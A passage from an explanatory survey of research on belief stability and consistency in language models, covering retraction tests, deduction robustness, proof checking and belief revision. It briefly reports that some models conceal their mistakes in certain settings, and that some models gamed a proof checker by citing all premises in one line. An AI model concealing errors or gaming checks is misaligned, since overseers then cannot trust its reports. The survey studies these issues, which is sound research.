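Testers can also keep the question the same and put irrelevant material before it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using a framework called P-StaT. They recorded which true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings a model accepted, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". Then they asked again after adding 100 statements to the prompt that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

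The retraction rate is the share of accepted true statements that the model no longer calls true. The table gives medians across 21 open models.

| Added statements | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names with the letter patterns of real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names with the letter patterns of fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction that is true within its own story | 17% | 29% |

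Invented names disrupted the models' stances more than fiction did, though the difference was smaller for medicines. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the models' training text probably includes Bikini Bottom but cannot include Norminsk. The statements that models stopped accepting were often ambiguous or obscure. For example, "Lima is in the United States" is true only of the Lima in Ohio.

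The prompt offered three options (true, false, and neither true nor false), and a change to either of the last two counted as a retraction, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that the models came to judge half of the statements false. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might treat the exercise as being about an imaginary world and choose "neither". That would still be a failure of stability, because the question was only whether the statement was correct, but the model would have misread the task rather than lost knowledge of geography.

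The paper also reports a version based on probes, in which the retraction rates stayed below 8%. The added statements never entered the model's context in this version. Instead, the experimenters retrained the probe with those statements labelled as true, then applied it to activations that the new labels could not affect. The low rates show that the probe's boundary between true and untrue statements barely shifts when some of its training labels change, so they can't establish that the model's internal belief survives while its answer changes.

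Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the block of 100 statements with one added statement at a time. They started from an idea of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, that a stable belief stays sufficiently probable given anything else the agent doesn't reject. Few beliefs would pass so strict a test, so the paper measures how often a belief passes. Let X be the set of statements the model does not reject, apart from the belief P itself, and t the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something. The graded stability of P is

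γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

If X has 200 members and the probability of P stays above the threshold for 176 of them, γ(P) is 0.88. A probe estimated the conditional probabilities from the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Across twelve models, the typical average γ was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines. The probability of P alone accounted for less than half of the variation in γ, so two beliefs can look equally strong but differ in stability. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" could have the same probability, but the second would be less stable if the model also found "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The underlying probabilities were exactly coherent in at most 0.21% of pairs, but they typically needed corrections of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points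 each. Here too, counting violations makes the models look much less coherent than measuring the size of the violations does.

To test whether γ predicts behaviour, the experimenters paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. Stability seems to help predict movement beyond what probability alone predicts, but the effect is small and uncertain. Movement was counted in either direction, so a model that became more committed to its original answer when challenged would also count as having moved.

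### Neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model always named Marcelo Viana. When the prompt showed other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis. Across all 995 questions, this kind of interference reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Giving the same answer 30 times to an unchanged prompt is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will keep that answer when the prompt changes.

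The paper's explanation is that a model holds on to a fact better if it also knows the surrounding facts. Someone familiar with Viana's career has more reason to trust the answer than someone who has memorised one line. To measure this, the researchers collected about eight neighbouring facts for each target, including prerequisites, implications and related topics. They scored the target as

score = (share of correct answers to the target) × (geometric mean of the shares of correct answers to the neighbours)

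Suppose a model always gets the target right, gets three neighbours right 90% of the time, and gets a fourth right only 10% of the time. The geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4), or about 0.52, so one poorly known neighbour can pull the score well below 0.9.

The score predicted robustness. When one instance of misleading peer discussion preceded the question, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6 points even on the 35% of facts with the highest scores, compared with 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. For the version of the model that reasons before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

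When peers assert a wrong answer, that is arguably a relevant change, because testimony is sometimes evidence. Another condition avoids this problem by including only true statements about the wrong person in the prompt, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer is Newton. These statements give no reason to change the answer, yet as more of these statements were added, accuracy fell sharply on the low-scoring facts and stayed relatively stable on the high-scoring ones.

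Unlike the other checks, this score requires an answer key, because it counts *correct* answers to the neighbours. Without a key, a tester could only check whether the answers are consistent with each other, for instance whether a person's dates of birth, graduation and appointment come in a possible order, and a model that gave a consistent but false biography would pass.

### Drift as a conversation grows

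A model's own earlier answers can also disturb its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, so each answer became context for the next. A model's own guess adds no new information about the world, so the probability of each option should stay the same *on average*, even if it rises or falls in individual runs. This is called the martingale property.

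For example, suppose a model initially gives option A a probability of 0.60. In runs where it writes A first, the probability of A rises to 0.70, and in the others it falls to 0.45. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so there is no drift. If the probability fell only to 0.55 in the other runs, the average would be 0.64, and the model would have become more confident in A just by answering.

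Llama-3.1-8B drifted in this way over roughly its first five answers to a commonsense question, after which the average probabilities settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a longer list of past answers works as a summary of the model's own uncertainty. They propose two remedies:

- **Seed answers:** ask the plain question several times in separate runs, and put those answers at the start of the sequence. The model then has the summary from the beginning.
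- **A self-consistency loss:** fine-tune the model so that its prediction for an early answer matches its average prediction for a later one, which serves as a fixed target. (This is unrelated to the voting method also called self-consistency.)

Both reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and the combination worked best. But the probabilities a model settles on are not necessarily better than those it started with. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when its answer came from a long unseeded sequence. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The paper calls the settled distribution the model's "true" belief, which is hard to accept when it is 28 points less accurate than a direct answer. Calibration results were also mixed. Fine-tuning with five seeds reduced the calibration error on the commonsense questions from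 0.107 to 0.067, but fine-tuning with one seed increased the error on a set of science questions from 0.125 to 0.194.

In an ordinary conversation, the added text contains reasoning as well as repeated answers, which makes a change of answer harder to interpret. A model that switches from a wrong option to the right one may have solved the problem in the meantime. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Skill at the task then can't explain a change in the model's belief as the context grows. The test also separates inconsistent beliefs from reasoning failures and biases.

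Size alone did not make models more consistent on this test. Further training on code and mathematics improved belief consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. A developer who measured only one of these would have missed part of the training's effect.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training rewards a model for giving matching outputs across wordings, contexts or repeated answers. The self-consistency loss is one version. Xu and colleagues tested another on 100 facts that Qwen-2.5-32B had got wrong. They first taught the model the right answers, then made a frozen copy to act as a teacher. The teacher answered each question without added context, and the student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities when the question came with related facts or general background text. After training, the student answered 93% of the questions correctly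 in ordinary conditions and 61% under interference. Two models that had learned the same facts by more conventional training answered 31% and 33% correctly under interference.

The objection to such methods is that they can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, because neither training loss compares the target with the facts. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle under six wordings out of ten, the easiest way to make its answers agree is to make it wrong under all ten, which lowers its accuracy on that question from 40% to zero. A tester who doesn't have the correct answer can then no longer detect the error, because the only sign of it was the disagreement between wordings.

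*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises the objection about misalignment, behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. If a model admits its mistakes in most settings but conceals them in some, training it to behave the same way everywhere might spread the honesty or the concealment, depending on which behaviour is the target. Errors of conduct are harder to catch than a wrong date because there is often no answer key.

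Researchers who train models for consistency largely accept that it does not make beliefs true. Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct, and that developers need other measures to keep those beliefs true and safe. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to protect false information against correction. They argue that correctness and stability are separate tasks, so developers can correct a model's beliefs before stabilising them. This worked in the experiment with 100 facts, where the researchers knew the right answers and taught them to the model first. The approach is less reassuring when nobody has checked the beliefs being stabilised.

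A further reply is that stable answers tend to be right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared the outputs of 26 models before and after changes to the prompt that kept to the topic but added nothing of substance. On six benchmarks covering reasoning, facts and code, answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. If a model's more stable answers are usually its better ones, training it towards them should correct more mistakes than it spreads. But the study measured stability without training for it. The relationship may weaken once a developer trains for stability, because training could make answers stable without making them correct. This is a good reason to follow Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, who advise treating their stability score as a description and not as something to optimise.

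Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore evidence. In the experiment with the frozen teacher, the contexts were related facts or background text, so the right response was always to keep the answer. A model could learn to do that by ignoring all context, much like the models that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pressure. To prevent this, a developer would have to include contexts that refute the original answer and train the model to change its answer in those cases.

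## Deduction: conclusions that depend only on the premises

Logic determines which changes to a prompt should change the answer to a deductive question. Premises entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three verdicts: "true" if the premises entail the conclusion, "false" if they entail its negation, and "unknown" if they entail neither. The verdict does not depend on the order of the premises or on whether they are true in the real world. Repeating a premise or adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the verdict either.

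Suppose a prompt tells a model to accept that all mammals lay eggs and that whales are mammals, and then asks whether it follows that whales lay eggs. The first premise is false, but in any world where both premises hold, whales do lay eggs, so the answer is yes. A model that relies on what it knows about whales will answer no. Background knowledge can also make a bad argument look good:

| Argument | Does the conclusion follow? | Answer that background knowledge suggests |
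|---|---|---|
| All mammals lay eggs. Whales are mammals. So whales lay eggs. | Yes | No, because whales bear live young |
| All roses are flowers. Some flowers are red. So some roses are red. | No, because the red flowers might all be tulips | Yes, because some roses are red |

### Noise and counterfactual premises

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, started from 520 yes-or-no questions about short texts that covered nine rules of inference. They altered the texts in two ways. One was to add noise, in the form of one, two or four irrelevant sentences before the premises, which should not change the answer. The added sentences were facts from Wikipedia, logical-sounding statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false".

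The other alteration makes a premise counterfactual by negating part of it, for example by stating that men are not mortal. This reverses the correct answer. There are seven altered datasets: three with noise, one with counterfactual premises, and three with both.

The experiment compared two ways of using a model. In informal reasoning, the model answers in ordinary language, either immediately or after writing out its steps. In autoformalisation, the model only translates the text and question into logical formulas, and a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules) works out the answer.

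Noise hardly affected informal reasoning, where average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74%. Translation did about as well on the original questions but lost 4 to 11 points when the text contained noise. The logical-sounding sentences and the tautologies caused most of this drop, because the models tried to translate them along with the premises. Many of the resulting formulas had syntax errors, and when the prover could not parse a formula, the experimenters substituted a random guess.

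Counterfactual premises reduced average accuracy by 12 to 13 points under both methods. The prover could parse the formulas as often as before, but more of them had the wrong meaning. A theorem prover applies the same rules whether or not a premise is true, but that doesn't help if the model translates the altered premise incorrectly. Sending error messages back to the model reduced the number of formulas that the prover couldn't parse, but didn't consistently raise accuracy.

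The drop of 12 to 13 points probably overstates the influence of background knowledge. Inserting "not" makes a premise more complicated as well as false. The share of questions whose correct answer was "no" also fell, from 340 of 520 in the original set to 80 of 160 in the counterfactual set, so a model that always answered "no" would drop from 65% to 50%. The models were also fairly weak by current standards, and the best was GPT-4o-mini.

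### Asking separately whether a statement is true

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, controlled the mix of answers with a benchmark called CounterLogic, in which half of the 1,800 arguments are valid and half have conclusions that agree with the facts. Across this and five other datasets, eleven models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with background knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though they were prompted to ignore factual correctness.

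The gap depended on the rule of inference. It was minimal for "if A then B; A; therefore B" but exceeded 30 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". It did not grow with the number of reasoning steps, so the length of the arguments alone probably does not explain it.

Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, with a prompt that first asks whether a statement is factually true and only then asks whether it follows from the premises. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points with this method, which they call Flag & Reason. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025) reports that the gap fell from 27 points to 11 in an earlier version of this work. The size of the effect therefore depends on details of the test, but the separate question removed at least half of the gap in both versions.

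A likely reason is that "Is this argument valid?" can prompt a model to judge both whether the conclusion follows and whether the argument's claims are true. Once the model has stated separately that whales don't lay eggs, its verdict on the argument can be about validity alone.

SemEval, a recurring competition in language technology, included a 2026 task on this bias, the tendency of models to overestimate the validity of arguments that fit world knowledge. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the scoring. Testers compute the difference in a model's accuracy between valid and invalid syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the ones above), and between plausible and implausible ones. The average of these two differences is the content effect. The final score is the model's accuracy, reduced according to the size of the content effect.

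A system by Fu, He and colleagues (2026) earned a perfect score on the subtask of judging validity, with every answer correct and a content effect of zero. The system reduces each syllogism to its logical form, partly with a language model, and looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The score is therefore partly due to the table. Deduction in general has no such table, because arguments can have any number of premises and forms.

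### Reordered and reworded premises

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which performance dropped by over 30% when the premises were not in the order the reasoning uses them.

Putting premises in an unnatural order can also improve answers. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises led most models to commit fewer of the fallacies typical of people. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked models whether a set of conditions could all hold at once. Order significantly affected performance on every type of problem, and on one type shuffling improved it, apparently by breaking up misleading runs of related conditions. Both improvements still violate fixed-premise stability.

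The requirement applies to the answers, not the processing behind them. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines how models can reason successfully on a task whose answer doesn't depend on order, even though their internal representations depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, change their verdict after a rewrite that logic guarantees to be harmless. Their method converts an argument into formulas, applies a law of logic, and has a language model translate the result back into English. The tested model then judges both versions. On average the verdict changed in

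- 14.8% of cases when the premises came in a different order,
- 15.9% when one premise appeared twice,
- 34.0% when labels such as "Pre4" replaced the meaningful predicates,
- 37.5% when the conclusion gained a false alternative, such as "or five times five equals one".

Reordering and repetition produced nearly the same rate, as we would expect if ordinary variation between runs accounted for much of it. The rate for the false alternative is partly an artefact. When the premises entail that the original conclusion is false, the extended conclusion is false only if five times five is not one, which no premise states. A model that sticks strictly to the premises could therefore reasonably answer "unknown". The rate for renamed predicates is better evidence that models rely on the meaning of words, though the renamed sentences are also harder to read.

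Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of sentence order from that of wording. Their prompts describe a line of people one neighbouring pair at a time, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and include a question about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every sentence in its converse form ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort.

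Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, because answers that become wrong offset answers that become right. GPT-5-mini answered 70% of the questions correctly in the original wording and 72% in an equivalent wording. Yet in 33% of the pairs, exactly one of its two answers was right.

Reasoning before answering removed nearly all of these failures in a newer model. For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's answers to the two wordings agreed in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and in 99.4% at high reasoning effort. Accuracy at high effort was also above 99%, so the test is saturated at these lengths. A near-perfect score doesn't show that a model can chain a thousand comparisons, because the question always concerns the people at the two ends, and a single sentence about either of them is enough to answer it.

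The failures returned in a separate condition with 2,048 people. At high effort, GPT-5.4 was right 94% of the time with the original wording and 65% with the equivalent wording, and its two answers agreed in 67% of pairs. Length may not be the only cause, because these prompts also differed in presentation. At low effort, the answers agreed more often, in 82.5% of pairs, but accuracy was lower, at 64.5% with the original wording and 53% with the equivalent one. Nearly all of that agreement came from a strong lean towards one answer.

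### Proofs that a program can check

A model can give the right yes-or-no verdict for the wrong reasons, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, asks models to write proofs, and a program checks every line. One of its tasks has 300 problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The statements use only numbered letters and logical connectives, such as "if A4 then A10", so knowledge of the world cannot interfere.

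Each inference in a proof has the form

p from p₁, …, pₙ

which claims that p follows from the n statements listed. The checker first confirms that every listed statement is a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result. It then calls a solver to find out whether the listed statements could all be true while p is false, and rejects the line if they could. A line may list at most five statements. Before Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced that limit, OpenAI models had tried to "prove" conclusions in one line by listing all the premises.

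Some of these problems are hard because their formulas hide a puzzle. In one, the formulas described a network whose points each had to take one of three colours, with no two connected points sharing a colour. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the network and found four points that were all connected to each other, so three colours were not enough. It then derived the contradiction case by case. But on a different problem, the same model inferred A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10, although A10 can be true when A4 is false. GPT-5.2 made a similarly elementary mistake when it inferred A15 from "A16 or A15".

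To test whether models could recognize their own invalid inferences, Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected every proof in which any of nine leading models had made one. They picked one faulty step from each proof and asked the model that had written it whether the step's conclusion followed. The models rejected every one of these steps. They also gave counterexamples, meaning assignments of true and false that make the listed statements true and the conclusion false, so they were not just answering "no" by default. When the models rated the difficulty of each judgment from 1 (trivial) to 5, every model's ratings averaged below 2.

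### The Epistemic Stability Index

The Epistemic Stability Index (ESI) scores models on these contradictions. It builds on what Arkoudas and Batzoglou call epistemic obligations, the commitments that one answer creates for others, as "Paris" did for "France" in the quiz example. Here, a model that writes a proof is obliged to accept each step of it.

The calculation for proof writing goes as follows:

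1. Collect the 300 proofs the model wrote.
2. Collect its verdicts on individual steps from those proofs, each presented alone.
3. Count the proofs that contain at least one step the model rejected, and divide by 300 to get a fraction r.
4. Convert r into the index:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

The index is 1 if no proof conflicts with the model's verdicts and 0 if every proof does. The constant γ, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou set to 5, makes the first few conflicts lower the index more than later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a step in 61 of its proofs, so r, the fraction of proofs with a conflict, is 0.203 and 1 + γr is 2.017. Its index is 1 − log(2.017)/log(6), or 0.61.

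| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Share of 300 | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Because of the logarithm, the index is not a probability, although the paper interprets it as one. The paper puts the chance that a proof by GPT-5.2 conflicts with the model's own verdicts at nearly 40%, but the observed share is 58 in 300, or 19%. Similarly, five of the nine models have an index below 0.5, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

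The shares in the table could also be too low, because the models judged only steps that the checker had already found faulty. The count therefore leaves out conflicts in which a model used a valid step in a proof but would reject that step in isolation.

### Finding proofs versus agreeing with oneself

A model can have a high index without being good at finding proofs. The model o3 proved only about 66 of the 300 conclusions (22%), and another 79 of its attempts contained an invalid inference. The remaining half or so failed in other ways, such as breaking the rules of the notation, and those failures don't lower the index. This helps explain why o3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5. A model that left all 300 answers blank would get a perfect index, just as a model that never changes its answers passes every test of stability.

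The difference is clearer in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, because their indices are almost equal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report the index for incorrect proofs alone, which is 0.14 for Gemini and 0.38 for GPT-5.2. By the formula, these values imply that Gemini wrote about 83 incorrect proofs and GPT-5.2 about 142, so Gemini proved about 72% of the conclusions and GPT-5.2 about 53%. But almost three-quarters of Gemini's incorrect proofs contained a step that the model itself would reject, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-5.2's.

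Checking a complete proof is a separate skill, and the best models in the study had nearly perfect scores on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 95% and Claude Opus 4.5 93%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' skill, because 247 of the 300 proofs were correct and a model could score 82% by approving them all. On the 53 faulty proofs, Gemini 3.0 Pro found the error 91% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%. GPT-5.2, which had the highest stability index, found it only 64% of the time.

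The newest models in these tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so the scores don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. A later model that proved nearly all the conclusions would automatically get a high index, because a correct proof has no faulty step for the model to reject. Testing whether such a model agrees with itself more reliably would require problems hard enough to make it fail and a separate score for the failed proofs.

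Since the models recognised every faulty step they were shown, a developer could have a model recheck each step in isolation before it submits a proof. How well this works depends on how often the model also rejects valid steps. When the models checked complete proofs, their most common error was to find fault with a correct one, and GPT-5.2 did this to 12% of the correct proofs. If it made this error as often on its own proofs, it would discard some correct ones.

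## Adding and withdrawing premises

Adding a premise never invalidates a deductive conclusion, but removing one can. Suppose a user tells a model to disregard the statement "Milo is a cat". The model can no longer use "every cat is an animal" to infer that Milo is an animal, but it shouldn't conclude that Milo is *not* an animal. If other premises in the prompt still imply that Milo is an animal, the model should keep its answer. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out rules for such changes long before language models existed, and several recent tests of models build on those rules.

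### The AGM theory

The standard theory of belief change takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains every logical consequence of its members. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe three operations on such a set:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from p together with K. It removes nothing.
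- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p without adding its negation.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes beliefs that conflict with it.

In their example, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that it is in Brazil. Giving up only her conclusion is not enough, because it still follows from the other three beliefs. She must also give up at least one of those, and logic doesn't determine which.

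The Levi identity, which bears the name of the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two operations (¬p is the negation of p):

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that Massaguassú is in Brazil, she first contracts her beliefs until they no longer imply that it isn't, perhaps by giving up the belief that the men are compatriots. Then she adds the new fact.

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) sets out eight postulates that a rational revision should satisfy. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from the set X, L is the set of all sentences, and ⊢ ¬p means logic alone refutes p.

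| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {p}) | The agent adds only p and what follows from p and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then Cn(K ∪ {p}) ⊆ K ∗ p | If p doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
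| Consistency | K ∗ p = L if and only if ⊢ ¬p | The new beliefs conflict only if p is itself a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p ≡ q, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Equivalent wordings have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ Cn((K ∗ p) ∪ {q}) | Learning p and q at once adds nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then Cn((K ∗ p) ∪ {q}) ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs revised by p, learning both at once also loses nothing. |

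Some of these postulates restate requirements of epistemic consistency. Extensionality requires fixed-premise stability under rewording. Inclusion and vacuity together imply that repeating an accepted premise changes nothing, because if p is already in a consistent K, then K ∗ p equals Cn(K ∪ {p}), which is K.

### Standard objections

The success postulate requires an agent to accept whatever it hears. An agent that obeyed it would believe a user who had lied or mistyped a date. Such an agent resembles the yielding model, although the yielding model also yields when the user supplies no information. One can fairly read AGM as describing what to do once the agent has decided to trust a report, but in many conversations that decision is the hard part.

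The postulates also constrain repeated revision only weakly. An agent that has to give something up needs an order of preference among its beliefs, which AGM theorists call epistemic entrenchment. Camargo points out that two people with the same beliefs may revise them differently because they differ in which ones they hold more firmly. But K ∗ p is only a set of beliefs, without a new order, so the theory doesn't determine what the agent should give up at the next conflict. To fix this, Camargo ranks possible worlds by plausibility and defines revision as a change in the ranks, so that each revision also produces the order used in the next.

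A further objection is that K contains no record of why the agent believes anything. Suppose a walker believes that it rained overnight and that rain makes the path muddy, and infers that the path is muddy. She then withdraws the belief that it rained. AGM permits her to keep believing that the path is muddy, because her remaining beliefs don't imply that it rained, even though she no longer has any reason to believe the path is muddy.

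### Truth maintenance and the priority example

The computer scientist Jon Doyle had already dealt with this problem in 1979, with a program called a truth maintenance system. The program stores one or more justifications with each belief. A justification lists beliefs that must be in force, and it can also list beliefs that must *not* be in force. When someone withdraws a premise, the program

1. marks the premise as out of force,
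2. finds the beliefs whose justifications mention it,
3. checks whether each of them now has a valid justification, and marks it as in or out of force accordingly,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 for every belief whose status has changed.

The walker's belief about the mud would go out of force at step 3, unless she had also seen muddy footprints.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, test whether language models make the same distinction. Their simplest task gives a rule for choosing among three candidates: take the one with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. Candidate B has priority, and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The right choice is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. In Doyle's scheme, "choose B" has two possible justifications:

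| Must be in force | Must not be in force | Valid before the withdrawal? | Valid after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has priority | (nothing) | Yes | No |
| B has the highest score | Somebody has priority | No | Yes |

B therefore remains the right choice, but for a different reason. If two of the scores are swapped, so that A has 9 and B has 7, B is still right at first because of the priority, but A is right after the withdrawal. The user sends the same message in both cases, so a model has to compare the scores to work out whether to change its answer.

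Earlier tests of withdrawal left out cases where the answer should stay the same. Park and colleagues note that in Dhanda's *DeltaLogic* (2026), removing a supporting premise always makes "unknown" the right answer, and that another benchmark, ReviseQA, removes premises only when the answer should change. A model that dropped its answer after every withdrawal would do well on those items. *DeltaLogic* also found other faults in small models, some of which kept outdated answers while others defaulted to uncertainty.

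### Dropping answers that still have support

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on the priority task and three other datasets. In bAbI, the premises are reports of people's movements. If Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, while withdrawing the second means she is still in the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown". Each model answered a question, was told in the same conversation that a premise had been withdrawn, and answered again, either directly or after writing a short reason. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

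| Dataset | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, direct answers were right 46.7% of the time when B should have stayed the choice, and 93.1% of the time when the choice should have changed. The second figure is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, because a model that wrongly ruled out B and chose the better of the other two would get all of those cases right. The logical datasets have a similar weakness, because whenever the answer should change, the new answer is "unknown". In bAbI, the model must find a particular earlier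 location when the answer should change, and models were less accurate in those cases than when the answer should stay the same.

The written reasons show that some models did remove the candidate from consideration. In one case, S, the candidate who lost priority, still had the highest score, 837, but Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B chose X as the highest scorer, with 774. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B compared all three candidates and kept S. On a ProofWriter problem, Qwen3-32B correctly stated that it could no longer derive a statement, but then confused contraction with accepting the statement's negation and answered "false" instead of the correct "unknown".

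When the answer should stay the same, writing a reason reduced the average loss of accuracy across the four datasets from 30.3 points to 10.7. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the priority task from 96.8% to 81.5% when the answer should change.

In nine of the models, the experimenters also blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to either the original evidence or the model's own earlier answer. On priority cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the earlier answer made almost no difference. This suggests that the models relied partly on the scores and weren't just repeating their earlier answers. On the other datasets, there was no consistent difference between the effects of the two blocks.

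Telling models to reconsider had little effect. In five of the models, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy on answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. On the priority task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so general advice was enough to produce most of the benefit there.

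Fine-tuning worked much better. After the same five models were trained on examples from a dataset, their accuracy on that dataset's questions whose answers should stay the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. But models trained only on that task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. If training had taught a general habit of rechecking the evidence, we would expect larger gains on these other datasets. The FOLIO results are also based on limited material, because Park and colleagues produced the 500 test cases from 24 original ones by renaming entities, shuffling premises and negating conclusions.

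Hardly any of the individual models scored near the 46.7% average. Direct accuracy on priority answers that should stay the same ranged from 0.2% for OLMo-3-7B to 97.8% for Qwen3-32B, and three of the ten models scored below 6%. A different choice of ten models could have produced a very different average. The sample also contains no closed model and nothing larger than Qwen3-32B, so the results don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 make this mistake. Qwen3-32B's near-perfect score suggests that capable models can solve the simple task, but its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 40.8% on FOLIO answers that should have stayed the same.

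### When an added premise should change the answer

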